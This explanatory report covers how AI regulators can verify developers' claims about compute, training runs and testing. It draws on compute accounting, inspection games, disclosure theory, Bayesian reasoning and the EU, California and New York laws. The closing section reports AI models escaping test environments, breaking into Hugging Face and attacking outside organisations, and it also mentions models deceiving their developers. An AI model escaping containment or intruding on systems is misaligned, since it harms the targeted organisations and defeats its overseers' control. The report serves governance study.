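# How a regulator can establish facts about AI model development it cannot directly observe

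## What a regulator needs to know and who holds the evidence

Verification, in AI governance, means checking whether what a company or a state says about its AI systems is true. A regulator may limit how much computing power can go into a model, or require the model to pass safety tests before release. But the developer, the company that trains the model, keeps most of the records and often has good commercial reasons to keep them private. Verification usually starts with a declaration, a formal statement by the developer about its chips, training runs, models or tests. The verifier, who checks the declaration, is the regulator, an inspectorate, or an outside assessor acting for either.

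Suppose a developer declares a single two-month training run for a model with 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), using 10 trillion tokens of text (a token is a word or a piece of one). Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations training takes, is roughly six times the parameters times the tokens, which gives 6 × 10²⁴ operations, or FLOP. If each chip has a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second and the run achieves 35% of that (its utilisation), the run takes about 4.8 million chip-hours (a chip-hour is one chip in use for one hour). That is about 3,300 chips working around the clock for two months. The regulator then finds out that the developer was renting 50,000 chips, far more than the declared run needed.

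Twenty thousand of the remaining chips could have trained another model in the same two months, with six times the compute of the declared one. They could also have been used for inference, which is running finished models to answer customers, or for small experiments, and both uses are normal. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that OpenAI's compute in 2025 was split roughly evenly between research and development and inference. It adds that most of the research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. An honest developer would therefore show the same kind of gap between its chips and its declared run. To learn more, the regulator needs other evidence from someone who holds it.

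### How a model gets made, and what each step leaves behind

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the stages of AI model development, which overlap in practice. Developers collect and clean text, images and other data. In pre-training, they run this data through the model for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, while an algorithm gradually adjusts the model's parameters, or weights. In post-training, they refine the model for particular uses by training it on selected examples or rewarding good outputs. This takes less compute than pre-training but a lot of human labour. One shortcut is distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one, possibly a competitor's.

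Developers alternate this work with tests, add software such as content filters, and put the system to use. Sometimes only their own staff can use it. Outside customers often use a model through an API, an interface that sends their questions to the developer's servers and returns the answers without giving them the weights. Other developers publish the weights for anyone to download.

| Step | What it leaves behind | Who holds it |
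|---|---|---|
| Getting chips | Sales and shipping records, rental contracts | Chip makers, server builders, cloud companies, the developer |
| Collecting data | Dataset versions, filtering rules, licences, invoices | The developer, data sellers, labelling contractors |
| Pre-training | Code, settings, logs, saved copies of the weights | The developer |
| | Chip use and electricity use | Cloud companies, data-centre operators, power suppliers |
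| Post-training | Examples, human ratings, further logs | The developer and its contractors |
| | Queries to another company's model, if the developer distilled it | That other company |
| Testing | Results, including bad ones, and release decisions | The developer; outside assessors for their own tests |
| Internal use | Usage logs, what employees remember | The developer and its staff |
| Release through an API | The model's answers | Anyone with an account |
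| Release of the weights | The weights | Anyone who downloads them |

The developer's own training records are the richest source of evidence. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) lists what a developer could record and sign for each run: dataset versions, training scripts, settings, chip type, start and end times, and a digest of the finished file. A digest is a short code computed from a file's contents. Any change to the file changes the code, so a developer cannot later pass off a different model as the one in the log. But the developer writes the log, and in the invented case the regulator would learn nothing about any other run from even a perfect log of the declared one.

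This is why evidence held outside the developer matters. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. They rent it from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle, which must know how many chips each customer has and for how long. Google DeepMind is part of a company that owns its chips, so a regulator has no outside cloud provider to ask. Outsiders do not know how Google divides its chips between the lab and its other businesses, so Epoch AI's 90% range for Google DeepMind at the end of 2025 is wide, from about 1.0 to 2.5 million chips (counted in equivalents of Nvidia's H100).

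Suppliers can sometimes identify where a single machine is. Bonifacic (2026), in *Restricted NVIDIA chips were installed at a Chinese data center*, reports that Bloomberg traced one server rack at a Chinese data centre to its manufacturer, Gigabyte Technology. Electricity use may also reveal a training run, since large runs create a regular pattern in a data centre's power draw. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) detected this pattern in simulated data in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*.

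Published weights can contain evidence about a model's development that the developer did not mean to publish. In Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, from November 2026, Will DePue recovered traces of the random starting values in Chinese models and searched for the hardware that would reproduce them. Six models from four companies matched Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which need a US licence for export to China. For all 24 models whose developers had named their hardware, the result matched what the developer had said. The method identifies the chip that created the starting values, and DePue infers, without proof, that the companies trained the models on the same kind of chip. The method cannot show where the chips were, how the companies got access to them, or whether anyone broke the export rules.

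Internal use of models is hard for a regulator to see because, as *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out, a public release generates signals that outsiders can observe and internal deployment does not. Outsiders know that Anthropic had an internal "Model 2" stronger than its best public model because the company wrote about it in an August 2026 risk report, as Gizchina's *Anthropic's Secret Model 2 Beats Mythos 5* (2026) recounts. Otherwise they depend on people willing to talk. Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) proposes that developers report what such models can do, how staff use them, what safeguards apply and who governs their use. These reports would help, but they would still be the developer's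 own account.

### Which facts are in question

A regulator may want to establish how much compute a developer used to train a model, which earlier models it derives from, what data went into it, which tests it underwent and what the results were, and whether the developer has other, undeclared models.

Some laws attach duties to models trained with more than a certain amount of compute. When a developer does not disclose the figure, outsiders have to estimate it. Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP* gives 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, labels the number "Speculative", and gives a probable range of 5 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶, a fourfold spread. In July 2026, Epoch AI still listed the training run for xAI's 2025 model Grok 4 as the largest known, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The same page puts growth in frontier training compute at about fivefold a year. At that rate, larger runs had very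 likely taken place by then, but outsiders could not estimate their compute.

A model's ancestry can be just as hard to establish. *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3 and of using restricted Nvidia chips in Thailand. Moonshot did not respond to requests for comment. The Unemployment Labs analysis supports the claim that Moonshot used restricted chips, since Kimi K3 is among the six models that match Blackwell, but it doesn't show whether the chips were in Thailand or whether Moonshot distilled Fable. The best evidence of distillation would probably be in Anthropic's server logs, but Anthropic is a competitor with an interest in the answer.

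The regulator needs to know which tests a developer ran but did not report, and to be sure that the tested model is the one in use. Outside evaluators can seldom establish these facts. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) says that developers generally let them question a model and read its replies, but not see the training data, algorithms or weights.

### Correctness and completeness

Checking a declaration for correctness means looking for false statements, and checking it for completeness means looking for omissions.

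Checking that a developer's declaration is correct is easier than checking that it is complete, because the declaration gives the verifier specific claims to test. If a developer declares a training run in March on certain chips with certain data, the verifier can ask for the logs, repeat part of the run, or question the engineers. The declaration is complete only if there were no undeclared runs, and the verifier cannot prove that by visiting declared sites, however many visits it makes.

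Nuclear inspectors faced the same difficulty. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) used to concentrate on material at sites that states had declared. In 1991 it uncovered a covert weapons programme in Iraq, according to a US Department of Energy timeline. In 1993 it began a programme to improve its checks on whether states' declarations were complete, according to its *Safeguards Glossary* (2022). Checking completeness still takes longer than checking declared material. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* counts 137 states that had both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and the protocol giving inspectors wider access. The agency could vouch for all nuclear material in 75 of them. In 61 it could vouch only for the declared material, because it was still evaluating whether there was any undeclared material. The IAEA has also written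 that it cannot address completeness effectively unless the state cooperates closely. An AI regulator would have trouble getting that cooperation, since a developer with something to hide will cooperate least on completeness.

The AI problem is easier to solve because large models need a lot of chips. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) propose compute accounting, which means checking that declared uses account for all the available computing capacity. They argue that electricity has too many other uses to be tracked this way, and that data and algorithms take up too little space. If the verifier knows of every chip and what it was doing, no chips are left for a hidden run.

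This works only above a certain size. Baker and colleagues limit themselves to activities that use thousands of high-end chips over several months, because smaller violations can't be distinguished from measurement error. They suggest that a threshold of hundreds of thousands of chips may be more practical. But Unemployment Labs estimates that one of the six Blackwell models, MiniMax-M3, took only 500 to 600 chips for two to three months, and that the largest took 2,000 to 3,000. The lower threshold might therefore miss MiniMax-M3, and the higher one would miss all six models.

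### The four checks

Baker and colleagues started from a framework that the IAEA uses and split the task into four checks, which they number as follows:

- **1.A:** The declared uses of compute are what the developer says they are.
- **1.B:** The declared models, data and code meet the rules.
- **2.A:** Known clusters of chips have no large undeclared uses.
- **2.B:** No large hidden clusters exist, including scattered chips under one owner's control.

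If all four hold, no large-scale use of compute broke the rules. Check 1.A covers correctness, and 2.A and 2.B together cover completeness. Check 1.B is needed because a developer can declare everything honestly and still break the rules, for instance if the training data it lists includes data the rules forbid.

The suspected run in the invented case could fall under any of three checks, depending on how the developer hid it. If the developer logged the chips as serving customers, the declaration is false and 1.A should catch it. If it left those chip-hours out of the log, that is a matter for 2.A. If it used a data centre that the regulator has never heard of, only 2.B will help. A sensible cheat picks the route with the lowest chance of discovery, so the whole system is about as good as its weakest check. With a 90% chance of detection on three checks and 20% on the fourth, the regulator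 has roughly a 20% chance. (Baker and colleagues add that a developer might also spread small violations over several routes, which this simple reckoning ignores.)

The weak point may well be 2.B. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record the data going in and out of a cluster. This addresses 1.A and 2.A, but the paper leaves hidden clusters out of its scope. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) expects that inspectors would very likely know about large clusters under an international agreement, but that violators might keep small secret ones. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) propose tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for secret buildings, partly because developers can increasingly train one model across many sites. This is plausible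 because the supply chain is concentrated. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* attributes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips to one manufacturer, TSMC.

However, a cluster that isn't secret can still be hidden from a particular regulator. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. A developer could rent some of the rest through another company.

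### What the developer can do about it

Two obstacles affect nearly every kind of evidence. The first is that the developer can shape or withhold it. The developer decides which logs to keep and which version of a model an assessor sees. Even when a model is publicly accessible, Baker and colleagues warn, a dishonest developer might recognise a verifier's questions by their content or internet address and return different answers. Developers also have real trade secrets, so a refusal to hand something over proves little.

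The other obstacle is that the developer can move. The UN Scientific Advisory Board points out that developers can rent data-centre capacity in other jurisdictions. They can also move the chips they own, the staff who know what happened, or the company's legal seat, and they can bargain by threatening to do so.

How much either obstacle matters depends on the developer. A cooperative developer makes mistakes and cuts corners but does not set out to mislead. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines four levels of audit, and the lower two suit such a developer. Very roughly, an audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 at the lowest level and $1 million or more at the next. These audits can find sloppy testing or a gap between policy and practice, but they cannot detect an undisclosed training run. Even at the second level, auditors assume that the company is not actively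 deceiving them.

At the other extreme is a firm protected by its own state, which can keep inspectors out, silence employees and supply chips from stocks that no outsider has counted. Scher and Thiergart design their methods for this opponent. Brundage and colleagues do the same at their highest level, which includes tamper-evident logs, unannounced inspections and several independent audit teams. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged that level infeasible but thought it could be possible in late 2027 if serious investment began soon.

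A firm that deceives its regulator without a government behind it falls between these cases. It may be clever and rich, but its employees can quit and talk, its suppliers keep their own books, and courts can order it to open its files. The third audit level of Brundage and colleagues is the closest fit. Auditors at that level could detect undisclosed major runs if the compute accounting works, but Brundage and colleagues did not expect it to be ready before early 2027. Scher and Thiergart leave domestic regulation and less capable adversaries to future work. Yet a national regulator that suspects a second training run is most likely to face this kind of developer, and methods too weak to use against a state may be good enough against a company.

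## How to weigh evidence from a party with reason to mislead

A developer's records are weaker evidence if the developer could profit by falsifying them. That depends on what the violation is worth, how large the penalty is and how likely the regulator is to find out. Arms control analysts and economists have worked out how these quantities are related, and similar reasoning helps a regulator decide what to conclude from a missing record or a possible false alarm.

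### When breaking a rule pays

An inspection game is a mathematical model of an inspector with limited resources and an inspected party that may break a rule if it expects to get away with it. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) traces these games to arms control problems of the 1960s and lists later uses in auditing and environmental surveillance.

*Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) considers a state that has signed an arms control treaty, but the same reasoning applies to a company. If the company obeys the rule, it neither gains nor loses. If it breaks the rule undetected, it gains G. If the inspector detects the violation, the company loses F. When the chance of detection is p, a violation is worth (1 − p)G − pF on average. This is negative when p exceeds G/(G + F), so the company then does better by obeying the rule.

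Suppose an AI provider has a turnover of $50 billion, the regulator can fine it 3% of that ($1.5 billion), and an undeclared training run would bring in $500 million if it went undetected. The provider would break even on average if the chance of detection were 0.5/(0.5 + 1.5), or 25%. It would gain an average of $100 million from the run if the chance were 20%, and lose an average of $100 million if it were 30%.

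The 25% figure assumes that a provider also loses the $500 million when the regulator catches it, for instance by having to withdraw the model. If it keeps the money and only pays the fine, the threshold is G/F, or 33%. The regulator also has to guess how large the gain is. If the run were worth $5 billion, the threshold would be 77%.

Avenhaus applies a similar model to fare dodging in Munich, where the city treasurer complained that ticket inspectors collected only about half of what they cost. One likely reason was that habitual fare dodgers often recognised the inspectors in time. An AI regulator has the same problem, so p must be the chance of catching a developer that is trying to avoid detection. That chance may be much lower than a test's success rate on developers that are not trying to avoid it.

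False alarms weaken deterrence because a firm risks a penalty even if it obeys. If the regulator wrongly accuses honest firms 10% of the time, and each accusation costs a firm $1 billion in delayed releases, obeying the rule costs $100 million on average. By Avenhaus's formula, this raises the probability of detection needed to deter violations from 25% to 30%.

Repeated inspections can raise the chance of detection. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an auditor who inspects 8 of a company's 20 controls, or internal safeguards, and finds 80% of the faults in those. The chance of finding a particular faulty control is 32% in one audit and about 69% over three yearly audits. This assumes the fault stays in place and each audit is an independent chance to find it. A two-month training run may be over before the next audit, and auditors who accepted a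 false log once would probably accept it again.

A larger fine lowers the threshold, but it may also lead the regulator to inspect less. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) calls this the "paradox of penalties". In equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its behaviour alone, a higher penalty reduces inspections and leaves the violation rate unchanged. In laboratory experiments, higher punishments reduced inspections, but offenders responded to them more than the theory predicts. The regulator can avoid the paradox by publicly committing to a level of inspection. In Avenhaus's model, the inspected party obeys when the inspector can make such a commitment credibly.

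A developer that can leave the country will leave rather than pay a penalty larger than its market there is worth. If staying is worth $500 million to the provider in the example, then F is at most $500 million, whatever the law allows, and the threshold rises from 25% to 50%. This ceiling is lowest for a small country with few customers. It is higher if the regulator can seize the firm's assets, if other countries will help collect the fine, or if moving staff and chips is expensive.

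### What silence means

In 1981 two economists argued that a party with private information gains nothing by keeping quiet. In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) imagines a seller of boxes that can hold up to 100 apples. The seller need not label a box but cannot lie on the label. If the label promises at least six apples, a sensible buyer concludes that the box holds exactly six, since a seller with seven would have promised seven. By the same reasoning, the buyer assumes that a box without a label is empty. The seller can't profit from being vague and might as well state the exact number.

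Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reaches the same result for "games of persuasion", in which an interested party, such as a regulated firm, chooses which facts to show a decision-maker, such as a regulator. The regulator assumes that any fact the firm withholds is very unfavourable, so the firm does best to disclose everything.

In theory, a regulator could ask AI developers for their test results and assume the worst of any that refused. But the argument for doing this needs strong assumptions. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) lists eight, several of which fail for AI developers.

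Grossman and Milgrom assume that the informed party cannot lie, because others can check its statements. An AI developer's statements are harder to check than a simple count of goods. *Silent Updates* (2026) found that providers may publish a lot of documentation while using contracts to limit outside evaluation. Cohere's terms of use restrict benchmarking, which means running standard tests on a model to compare it with others. In July 2025 Anthropic revoked OpenAI's access to its Claude models under a clause about competing products, and press reports linked this to benchmarking. A law could give the regulator a right to test models, but checking a developer's claim that it had no other training runs would still be expensive.

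The argument also holds only if disclosure does not harm the developer. According to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores companies on 100 indicators, Google acknowledges that it does not publicly disclose information on 30 of them. It says that disclosing compute and model architecture could reveal trade secrets and make reverse engineering easier. AI21 Labs published a training compute figure of 6 × 10²³ FLOP in 2024 but none in 2025. Developers can also have worse reasons for silence, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that it can conceal the use of copyrighted or unlicensed training data. Public silence is therefore weak evidence, but the regulator could conclude more if the developer refused to show it the same information in confidence.

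The developer must also have the information, and the regulator must know that it does. In Milgrom's model the buyer can check even the statement "I have reported everything I know," which a regulator can rarely do. *Certification Design with Common Values* credits Dye (1985) with showing that if some sellers don't know how good their products are, sellers with bad news can pass themselves off as uninformed. Similarly, a developer can claim it never tested whether its model would help someone build a biological weapon, and the regulator may be unable to tell whether it did and got a bad result. A duty to disclose can make matters worse. Dranove and Jin give the example of a drug company that might study side effects less if it had to disclose all its findings. The regulator therefore has to require developers to run the tests as well as disclose the results.

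Milgrom also considers a buyer who can review only some of the data, and finds that the seller shows the most favourable items. A developer that ran 200 tests could do the same to a regulator with time to read only 20, unless the regulator chose which 20.

A regulator has to be suspicious enough when a developer withholds information. In an experiment reported in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), players with private information disclosed it when it was favourable and withheld it when it wasn't. Many of their counterparts were not sceptical enough about silence unless they got repeated feedback. An AI regulator gets little feedback, because it never learns about the violations it misses.

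### Adverse inference and the burden of proof

The disclosure argument is still useful because a regulator can use its premises to judge when silence is informative. An adverse inference is the conclusion that a party refused to produce evidence because the evidence would have hurt it. This inference is reasonable if the developer has the record, or had a duty to keep it, and can hand it over with little burden and in confidence. Tax authorities use a related idea when they penalise missing records.

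A guilty developer may do best to withhold evidence unless the regulator can treat the refusal as a sign of guilt (an "adverse inference"). If the fine is $1.5 billion for an undeclared training run but $10 million for withholding the logs, the developer will withhold the logs. Baker and colleagues suggest that verifiers could presume that a party that refuses to cooperate has broken the rules, as in nuclear non-proliferation. The rules could also make refusal a violation.

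A record may be missing because someone was careless. *Silent Revision* (2026), which measured undisclosed changes to AI developers' safety frameworks (their policies for managing catastrophic risks), points out that people who write a changelog know which changes they intended and leave out any they didn't notice. This would explain uneven gaps in a developer's records, but it is a poor explanation if most of the gaps favour the developer.

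Shifting the burden of proof to the developer goes further, because the regulator then rules against a developer that can't show it complied. But an honest firm may be unable to prove a negative. Harack, Trager and colleagues observe in *Verification for International AI Governance* that a state can prove it has an AI capability by demonstrating it, but may struggle to prove that it lacks one. Similarly, a developer without a secret model can open all its files, and the regulator can still suspect that there are others. A party may also refuse inspection for a reason unrelated to the suspected violation. Harack and colleagues mention Saddam Hussein, who obstructed UN inspectors because he feared that foreign powers would use what they learned about his regime's security to attack it. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) adds that putting the burden on providers may make it more expensive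 to enter the market and so favour large incumbents.

It would be fairer to make the developer account for something finite, such as its chip-hours. The developer in the earlier example rented 50,000 chips, which gave it about 72 million chip-hours over two months. It cannot prove that it has no second model, but it may be able to produce convincing logs for all but 3 million chip-hours. Even if the regulator assumed that the missing 3 million all went to a hidden run on those chips, that run would have been smaller than the declared one, which took 4.8 million chip-hours at the same utilisation.

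### How much to believe an alarm

Bayes' theorem is the standard rule for updating a probability when new evidence arrives. Suppose the regulator believes, before any testing, that 5% of developers have an undeclared training run. Its test catches 99% of violators and wrongly flags 3% of honest developers, though real detectors may do worse. Among 1,000 developers, the test would flag on average 49.5 of the 50 violators and 28.5 of the 950 honest developers, so only about 63% of those flagged would be violators. This is enough to justify an inspection but not a large fine, since more than a third of the flagged developers would have done nothing wrong.

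The result depends heavily on the starting figure, called the prior. If only 1% of developers are violators, the same alarm means a 25% probability that the flagged developer is one. A regulator that deters most violations should therefore put less trust in each alarm.

Using odds makes it easier to add further evidence. A 5% prior means odds of 1 to 19. An alarm is 33 times as likely if there is a violation (99% divided by 3%), so the odds become 33 to 19, or the same 63%. Suppose an employee then reports a secret training run, and such a report is ten times as likely if the run exists. The odds become 330 to 19, or about 95%.

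This multiplication works only if the two sources are independent, meaning that an error in one doesn't make an error in the other more likely. Suppose the second source is instead a usage report from the data-centre operator whose meters supplied the data for the test. If a faulty meter caused the alarm, the report will probably be wrong too. If the report would confirm 99% of true alarms and 95% of false ones, a confirmation is only 1.04 times as likely when there is a violation as when there isn't, and it raises the probability of a violation from 63% to 64%.

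Baker and colleagues describe six "largely independent" layers of verification: security features in chips, taps on the network between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews, and national intelligence. Some may be less independent than they look. For example, if only a few loyal employees know about a secret run, whistleblower programmes and interviews could both fail.

Deception matters most when a test finds nothing. If the test catches 99% of violations, a clean result lowers the probability of a violation from 5% to about 0.05%. But if violators know how the test works and can evade it half the time, the probability falls only to about 2.6%.

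The regulator can also treat a refusal as evidence. Suppose it initially puts the probability of a violation at 5%. If 80% of violators and 40% of honest developers would refuse to hand over their training logs, a refusal raises that probability to only about 10%. If the regulator instead offers to read the logs in a secure room without copying them, and 80% of violators but only 5% of honest developers would still refuse, a refusal raises it to about 46%. A refusal is much stronger evidence in the second case because the regulator has protected trade secrets, which gives honest developers less reason to refuse.

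### The least guarded route

Independent checks on the same activity reinforce each other. If two sensors each have a 50% chance of detecting a hidden run, and they miss runs for unrelated reasons, the chance that at least one detects it is 75%. Checks that each cover a different route to a hidden run don't combine this way, because the developer needs only one route.

Suppose the search for hidden clusters (check 2.B) has a 20% chance of detecting a violation, and the other three checks each have a 90% chance. The average is 72.5%, above the 25% threshold for the provider with the $50 billion turnover. But if that provider uses a hidden cluster, its chance of detection is only 20%, which is below the threshold, so the violation is profitable. Raising the other three figures to 99% would not change its decision.

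Some routes cost more than others, so the one with the lowest chance of detection is not always the most attractive. If hiding a cluster costs an extra $400 million, the developer gains only $100 million if it succeeds and loses $1.9 billion if the regulator finds out. The threshold for this route falls to 5%, so a 20% chance of detection is more than enough to deter it. Avenhaus cites an arms control analysis that accounts for profit and concludes that inspectors should work hardest where violations are most profitable, which is also where violations are concentrated.

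Evidence that covers every route is especially valuable because the developer probably knows better than the regulator which route is most attractive. Baker and colleagues think whistleblower programmes could help with all four checks, although their effectiveness depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are. Suppose there is an independent 10% chance that an employee will report a violation, whichever route the developer takes. The chance of detecting a hidden cluster then rises from 20% to 28%, which is just enough that the developer would expect to lose from the violation if hiding the cluster costs nothing extra.

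## Declarations, document demands and outside assessors

The easiest way for a regulator to learn about a model is to require the developer to declare the facts and to punish false declarations. The EU, California and New York have passed laws that do this. Only the EU's law also lets officials examine the model themselves.

### The EU's compute threshold

The EU's AI Act covers companies that offer general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. According to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, all these companies, called providers, must draw up technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If a model poses "systemic risk", roughly the potential to do harm on a large scale, its provider must also notify the Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents.

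Under Article 51 of the Act, the Commission presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total. Article 52 gives the provider two weeks to notify the Commission after the model passes this threshold or the provider learns that it will. A provider that plans a very large run may therefore have to declare it before the run ends.

The provider can try to rebut the presumption by arguing that its model is an exception. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that this argument must rest on the model's capabilities. The provider bears the burden of proof, which is hard to meet because a model that fails a test for a dangerous ability might have passed with better prompts. If the argument fails, the heavier duties apply. The Commission can also designate a model that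 the provider never declared, but only if it learns that the model exists.

The developer in the earlier example declared a run of 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the threshold. The suspected second run would have used six times as much compute, or 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is well above the threshold. The developer would escape all the heavier duties by hiding that run.

Outside estimates of compute are good enough to show whether a model exceeds a legal threshold when the model is far from it. Epoch AI's estimated range for Claude Opus 4 lies entirely above the EU's threshold. But California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations falls inside that range, so a Californian official would need the developer's own figure to tell whether the law covers the model.

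### What the Commission may demand

Article 91 lets the Commission ask a provider for its documentation and any other information needed to check whether it obeys the Act. If the answers are insufficient, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so.

Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the European Commission can ask for source code, model weights and access to the infrastructure that hosts the model, up to "all levels of access granted to employees". It can also make the provider switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do. This makes it harder for a developer to recognise a verifier's questions and change the answers, but it does not prove that the model being evaluated is the one customers use.

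Article 101 sets the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies whether a provider breaks the Act's main rules, ignores a request for information, gives a misleading answer or refuses access to a model. On paper, a provider therefore can't lower its maximum fine by withholding evidence.

These powers are better suited to checking what a provider has declared than to finding what it has left out. An evaluation under Article 92 concerns a particular model, so the Commission has to know about the model first. It could use Article 91 to ask for a list of all large training runs and fine a provider that left one out, but it would need other evidence to discover the omission. Neither article mentions searching a data centre or questioning employees under oath.

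The Commission also has few people for this work. Its AI Office, the department that enforces these rules, has 140 staff, of whom 40 work on AI safety (Agence Europe, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*).

### What California and New York require

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its strictest requirements apply to "large frontier developers", which have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and, when they release a new frontier model, a report that, according to Mayer Brown (2025), covers their risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. They can redact trade secrets, but according to PolicyRisk's *California SB 53*, they must explain each redaction and keep the full version for five years. A later investigator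 would therefore know that a record should exist, and could draw an adverse inference if the developer did not produce it.

SB 53 also covers models that only the developer's own staff use. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it sets, a large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. An earlier version of the bill would have made these assessments public, but according to a California Assembly bill analysis, lawmakers made the summaries confidential. The office can learn from them what the developer thinks about its risks, but the developer writes them, and SB 53 gives the office no power to test the model.

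California's duty to report AI accidents is narrow. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) gives the deadline as 15 days after discovery, or sooner if someone is in imminent danger. The category for loss of control covers only cases in which the model causes death or bodily injury. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes another category, for models that deceive their developer in ways that show a materially greater risk of catastrophe. An AI agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own) could break into another company's computers without falling into either category.

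The bill's maximum penalty was reduced from $10 million to $1 million. Suppose a developer would gain $500 million by hiding something, as in the earlier example. Even if it lost that gain when caught, a $1 million fine would deter it only if the chance of detection were above 99.8%. If it kept the gain, even certain detection would not be enough. The law has to rely on bad publicity, lawsuits and the developer's wish to stay on good terms with the state.

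New York's RAISE Act will take effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, after amendments that brought it close to California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* finds that the two laws require identical frameworks and transparency reports. New York also adopted confidential reporting on risks from internal use. Its 72-hour deadline for reporting accidents is stricter than California's, but legislators dropped an earlier requirement for outside audits, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*.

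A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, funded partly by fees on large developers, will enforce the Act. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the department's power to write further rules as broad, so it may require more from developers later. The federal government could interfere with the Act. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) recounts that in December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome.

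| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the heaviest duties | Providers of models above 10²⁵ FLOP, or that the Commission designates | Developers with a model above 10²⁶ FLOP and revenue above $500 million | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million |
| Models used only internally | Lawyers disagree | Confidential risk summaries, usually every three months | Confidential risk summaries |
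| Deadline for reporting accidents | Without undue delay | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Can officials test the model? | Yes | No | No |
| Maximum fine | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

### The first enforcement round

EU obligations on providers of general-purpose AI models began in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them for another year. In the meantime, the AI Office held what it calls technical compliance dialogues with providers. The Commission still describes these dialogues as its "first tool of choice" and reserves its formal powers for cases where talks are not enough.

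In May 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software packages. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that OpenAI did not file the incident report the Act required, as the Commission has acknowledged. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

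The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on August 2. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they protect their models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model after release (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*).

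The Commission also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. It chose companies that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions. This was a sensible place to start, because anyone can see that a summary is missing, while finding out whether a published one is true takes much more work.

These requests were mild by the standards of the Act. According to Euractiv, if a company doesn't answer, the Commission can send a second request, and can fine the company if it ignores that one too.

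In September Google disclosed that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies during a cybersecurity test. By mid-October the AI Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's break-ins. Citing a Euronews report, Constantin (2026) writes in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these insufficient. It wanted to know how the companies contain and test their models, and whether the break-ins had affected organisations in the EU.

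On December 4 Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which it might open in December or January.

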